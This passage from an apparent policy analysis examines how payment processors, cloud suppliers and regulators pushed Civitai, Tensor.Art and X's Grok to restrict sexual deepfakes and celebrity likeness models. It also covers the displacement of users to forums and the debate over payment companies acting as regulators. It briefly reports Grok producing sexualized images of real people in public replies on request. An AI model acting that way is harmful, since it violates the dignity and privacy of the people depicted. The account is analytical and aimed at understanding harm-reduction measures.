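| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
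| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity clearly did not collapse on these sites, but the evidence that it moved there from MrDeepfakes is weaker. On Site A the rise began in March, before either event, perhaps because users anticipated the new law or because a British online safety deadline fell that month. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which disrupted activity in the weeks just before the vote. Its p-value of 0.100 was also the lowest possible with so few comparison boards. Image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised activity in AI sections but not in other kinds of pornography, even without a new law.

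Civitai made both of its rule changes within weeks of the House vote, so the measured gaps include any effect those changes had on these forums, and the method cannot separate the causes.

### What removal cost users

The volunteers could not archive every model because Civitai made many inaccessible sooner than they expected. One volunteer told the others that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". The archive in *Monet* had direct download links for only 69% of its harmful models. The rest had links to pages on other sites, which are useless once the host deletes the model.

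The removal also made models harder to find. On Civitai, a newcomer could search for an actress by name and see sample pictures, while the copies on Hugging Face were useless to anyone who did not know about the index. In July 2025, a 4chan user quoted by Medeiros and colleagues complained that since the ban "we had to make private new ones" and that models of two celebrities were nowhere to be found.

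People who knew how to train models could replace the ones they had lost, and some had never relied on Civitai for models of the people they targeted. Another 4chan user claimed to have made LoRAs "of every girl I know". People without those skills had to ask others, usually without success. Of 17,702 requests for images in the same study, only 62 received a direct reply with a picture or a file.

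Newer tools, however, are making likeness models less necessary. Video generators can animate a single photograph, so a user with one picture of a classmate no longer needs to find or train a model of her. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the synthetic sexual images and videos on the 4chan board they studied depicted people who were not celebrities, including 60% of the videos and 53% of the images.

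## Other cases in which a supplier set the rules

Another supplier had put pressure on Civitai before the payment companies did. In December 2023, a year and a half before the likeness ban, the company that ran Civitai's image generator dropped Civitai as a customer within days of a damaging news report.

### OctoML's exit

OctoML, a cloud computing company, used Amazon's servers to generate pictures from Civitai users' prompts. On 5 December 2023, 404 Media reported that leaked internal chats at OctoML described some of these pictures as material that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai and add safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. It then added a sexual-image filter that Civitai's community manager called "very conservative" and likely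 to block harmless pictures too. By 9 December, OctoML had ended the relationship.

Civitai gave users a link to OctoML's contact form so they could complain, and said it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday morning it was telling them it had found a "potential" new partner and that sexual images could return the next day. It is unclear whether it met that date, but the interruption cannot have lasted long enough to change the site, where the share of "not safe for work" images kept rising into 2024.

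OctoML was easy to replace because it sold computing time, and any company with suitable processors could run the image models, which were free to download. OctoML's departure also did not affect users who generated pictures on their own computers. Civitai adopted two lasting safeguards that week, the celebrity filter and the automatic measure against sexual images of children. It introduced both on the day of 404 Media's report, before OctoML left, so the press probably deserves more credit for them than OctoML does.

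### Tensor.Art

Tensor.Art had fewer options. Many of Civitai's model makers had moved there after the likeness ban, helped by a feature that copied their models across. On 11 July 2025 Tensor.Art announced that within 72 hours it would "temporarily" restrict pornography and content based on real celebrities, and switch off the import feature.

In a Discord announcement quoted by 404 Media, the company cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities". It added that the controversy over real people on Civitai had reached it through the import feature. The feature, which had brought in Civitai's users, apparently also exposed the company to Civitai's payment problem.

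As with Civitai, the only evidence for the demand is the company's own account, and Tensor.Art did not name the card organizations or the regulators. The claim is still plausible, because the company was turning away users it had just gained. It promised to look for ways to restore the hidden content, but some restrictions seem to have remained after the summer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed sites for sexual video models, using download data from October, and left Tensor.Art out of its counts because the site moderated explicit content. The paper did not report whether celebrity models had returned.

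### Civitai without card payments

Civitai had changed processors before without much trouble. In August 2024 it moved to Paddle and presented the switch to users as a way to add PayPal and Alipay (*Paddle*, 2024). Paddle may therefore have been the processor that left in May 2025, although Civitai has not confirmed this. This time Civitai had no ready substitute. Over the following months it sold gift cards, experimented with cryptocurrency and tried ZKP2P, a system for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency with other individuals.

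These methods kept the site open but lost it customers. Civitai (2025) disclosed in October that the number of users buying Buzz had fallen 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Activity had fallen much less by June. Some of the missing buyers may still have been spending Buzz they bought in May, when Civitai urged everyone to stock up before the deadline, but many people evidently kept using the site without paying.

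In the same post, Civitai gave a new account of how the dispute began, writing that payment processors had told it in January 2025 to remove all explicit content or lose their service: "Not 'moderate better.' Not 'reduce.' Remove." If so, the company spent the spring offering concessions that fell well short of the original demand, which would explain why neither the April rules nor the likeness ban restored card payments. Civitai wrote this nine months later, while defending an unpopular change, and again named no processor.

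### Stability AI's licence

Stability AI, the model developer that released Stable Diffusion, changed its acceptable use policy from 31 July 2025 to prohibit sexually explicit output. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai withdrew the affected Stability models from its generator, along with 563 add-ons and other derivatives, and removed explicit images made with them.

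This came to fewer than 6,000 images, a tiny fraction of what users published on the site each month. Users could still make explicit pictures with two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which the new policy did not affect. The 563 derivatives had seen little use, and they remained available for download. Like Civitai's old rules on real people, the policy restricted activity on the site without removing the model files.

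Stability AI had far more influence over the use of its models in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, than it did in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues argue that usage terms are effectively unenforceable once people can download a model, and that the important decisions were the ones the company made at release. The model's training data included a substantial amount of pornography, and users who downloaded the model could disable its content filter. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 four months earlier, but kept it on its own servers and filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished images. Some explicit pictures got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. By 2025 Stability AI could set rules for its newer models, but it could not recall the old ones.

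### Stripe returns, for a separate site

Civitai regained card payments by splitting its site in two. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, which at first was only a view of the main site with explicit content filtered out. On 13 October it made Green a separate service with its own currency, Green Buzz, which users could buy by card through Stripe.

The deal also changed the main site. Users had been able to spend Blue Buzz, the free currency they earned by taking part, on any image. From October they could spend it only on non-explicit images, and explicit ones required Yellow Buzz. Civitai told users who had saved up Blue Buzz and made only explicit images that "the alternative was no Civitai at all". It said the change was essential for adding card payments safely and would make it harder for people to use free credit to probe its safety filters.

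In 2023 Stripe was much less strict, and served Civitai as a whole despite its own ban on pornography. 404 Media found that Stripe also served Mage.Space, an image generator that reserved sexual pictures for subscribers paying $4 or $15 a month. Mage.Space prohibited nonconsensual deepfakes, but reporters could still find them on the site by searching for a celebrity's name and a sex act. Stripe's existing terms would have excluded both sites, so the main change by 2025 was in enforcement.

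Separating the pornography probably made Civitai's deal with Stripe possible. By Civitai's own account, processors had asked for removal and had rejected better moderation as an answer. In its review of the year's moderation work, however, Civitai credited the deal to its screening systems, which it said let compliance partners see how much control it had. Good screening must have helped, because a site that promises no explicit content has to be able to detect it.

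### The two sites in late 2026

According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, Civitai split its site further in April 2026, moving its full catalogue and its adult community to a second address, civitai.red, where users could pay only in cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor advertising for Civitai's customers, so this is weak evidence for the details. However, Civitai's own update notes, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), confirm that civitai.com and civitai.red were both running that autumn, with mature content confined to civitai.red.

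Both sites offer many of the same files. Since November 2026, a maker can give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site, while the downloads and reviews are shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com version of the listing for mature content. A model can therefore look respectable on the site where people pay by card and explicit on the site where they pay in cryptocurrency. This arrangement again regulates how a model is displayed more closely than the file itself.

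In September 2026 Civitai also dropped one of its April 2025 rules, the ban on sexual content involving "mind-altered states", from civitai.red. It still prohibited drugs in sexual content and anything nonconsensual, and the terms on civitai.com did not change. The reason is uncertain, but Civitai adopted the rule to keep card payments and has little need of it now that the site no longer takes cards.

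The *Policy Update* raised the prospect of consent verification in May 2025, but no such feature has appeared in these notes. The company recorded hundreds of changes between August and November 2026, from animated stickers to a new appeals form, but none let a person approve a model of themselves. The closest was a requirement that people training add-ons for one video model, MiniMax H3, confirm that they had the right to train and share them, a step that did not involve the person depicted.

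Civitai's lack of a consent check matters more now than it did in 2025. In November 2026 Releasebot recorded a new service that lets users hire a creator to make a LoRA, with Civitai holding the Buzz until the customer accepts the work. Civitai has to rely on its ban and on software that looks for celebrities and other known people, which does little to protect private individuals.

### Grok

The same kind of content can fare differently at a larger company. One example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted on X, which they could do without finding a LoRA or knowing how to use one. Grok answered many of these requests with sexualized pictures in public replies.

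On 9 January, in its first substantial response, X limited image generation in those replies to paying subscribers. Because users now had to pay to use the feature there, the companies handling X's subscriptions were in much the same position as Stripe at Mage.Space in 2023. No card network or major processor announced that month that it would stop serving X or xAI. They may have objected in private, but they set no public deadline like the ones Civitai and Tensor.Art had faced.

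Governments acted instead. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Regulators moved quickly by their usual standards, and the company changed its product within about two weeks of the first widespread reports.

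The comparison is not exact. Sexual content was central to Civitai's business, whereas X sold subscriptions that covered many other things, so a processor can more easily classify Civitai as an adult merchant. But the difference in size also seems relevant. A processor that drops Civitai loses the fees from a few tens of thousands of customers, while one that drops X loses a major account and antagonizes a powerful company.

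### Why card companies are hard to replace

OctoML and Stability AI had little power over Civitai because substitutes existed for what they supplied. Civitai could also replace a payment processor, as it did in 2024, but nearly every processor uses the same few card networks, so a site that switches must still follow the networks' rules. Cryptocurrency avoids those rules, but Civitai lost more than half of its paying users when cryptocurrency became one of the few payment options left.

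Since October 2021, Mastercard's standards for adult content have required a site's bank to certify that the site verifies the age and identity of everyone depicted, keeps proof of their consent and reviews content before publication. The site must also resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days. These standards suit a studio that hires performers, but a site full of synthetic pictures uploaded by strangers would struggle to meet them. It could not document consent for a sexual deepfake made without the subject's knowledge.

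The adult standards do not explain the removal of clothed film stars. Mastercard has a much broader rule, which prohibits transactions that are illegal or that, in its judgment, may damage its reputation. A cautious bank or processor could apply that rule to almost anything controversial without a specific demand from Mastercard. This may be why Stripe could blame its banking partners for the restrictions on itch.io while Mastercard denied having required any.

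### Payment companies as regulators

The best argument for using this power is that it worked when other methods had not. Years of press coverage had not persuaded Civitai to give up its likeness models, but its prospective payment partners got them removed within a week. Tensor.Art's deadline was three days. Courts and legislatures rarely act that quickly, and a card network's rules apply in many countries at once.

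Farid raised the idea of financial pressure in 2023, as did Gorwa and Veale. In August 2025, three months after Civitai's ban, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to payment companies asking them to do more to deny service to sellers of nonconsensual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues argue more generally that obstacles can meaningfully reduce harm even when determined users get around them. They regard model-sharing sites as a bottleneck because many people depend on a small number of them.

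However, they address their recommendations to the developers and the sites, and their data suggest a reason. They compared ten families of downloadable video models and found that one, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 94% of the explicit videos they counted on Civitai. They treat explicit videos in general as a proxy for nonconsensual ones, which is a considerable assumption. But if so much of the output depends on one developer, safeguards built into the model before its release could reach people who download it for free and run it at home, over whom card companies have no influence.

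People in the adult industry have a longer, mostly bad experience of payment companies acting as regulators. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade association, told 404 Media in 2023 that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey. He said such bans pushed performers into a "financial red light district" of services that took far more of their income. GoAskAlex, a performer whose work appeared in Reddit forums from which Civitai users had collected training pictures, complained that limiting sex workers' access to their money while enriching "those who exploit them" was all too common. Also in 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers.

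Stabile thought it "a slap in the face" that Stripe served AI sites which exploited performers' images while refusing the performers themselves. He was not defending Civitai. A supporter of payment pressure could reply that Stripe has since addressed half of this complaint by serving only the non-explicit part of Civitai. Stripe still refuses consensual adult work, which is the half Stabile's members would most like corrected. Both halves support his underlying point that payment companies enforce such rules according to their own sense of risk, and that consent may have little to do with it.

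The payment companies' secrecy is a separate problem. When Civitai removes a model, the user can now appeal through a form, and since August 2026 the notice has stated which rule the model broke. Civitai received no comparable notice that it could show its users. It did not name the companies that made the demands or disclose their terms, so nobody outside could judge whether a narrower rule would have satisfied them. Someone who had made a satirical model of a politician had no one to appeal to, because Civitai said the decision was not its own.

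The incentives also favour removing too much. A processor earns a small fee on each payment, from which it must also pay the bank and the card network. It has to weigh that fee against the chance of a scandal or a penalty from a network, and it bears none of the loss when lawful fan art disappears. A processor will usually do better to refuse a small merchant with a bad reputation, but by the same calculation it can give a company the size of X much more latitude.

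Civitai responded in October 2025 by announcing "deCivitai", a plan for thousands of communities to run their own versions of the site with their own rules, so that no payment processor or government could shut them all down. The company wrote that asking permission had proved "a losing game". If the plan succeeded, it would weaken the strongest argument for payment pressure, because there would be no single site to put pressure on. The loss of half its buyers suggests that most customers would not go to much trouble to keep buying from Civitai without credit cards.

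US policy on refusing financial services is mixed. In the same month as the attorneys general's letter, President Trump signed an executive order against denying these services to customers over their politics, their religion or lawful business that a provider disfavours for political reasons. The order told bank regulators to stop using reputational risk as grounds for such refusals, but it left the card networks' own rules in place. A payment rule confined to nonconsensual sexual imagery would fit both the order and the letter, because the attorneys general were concerned with that material and much of it is illegal. The rule Civitai adopted in May 2025 was broader and also covered Indiana Jones, a fictional character.
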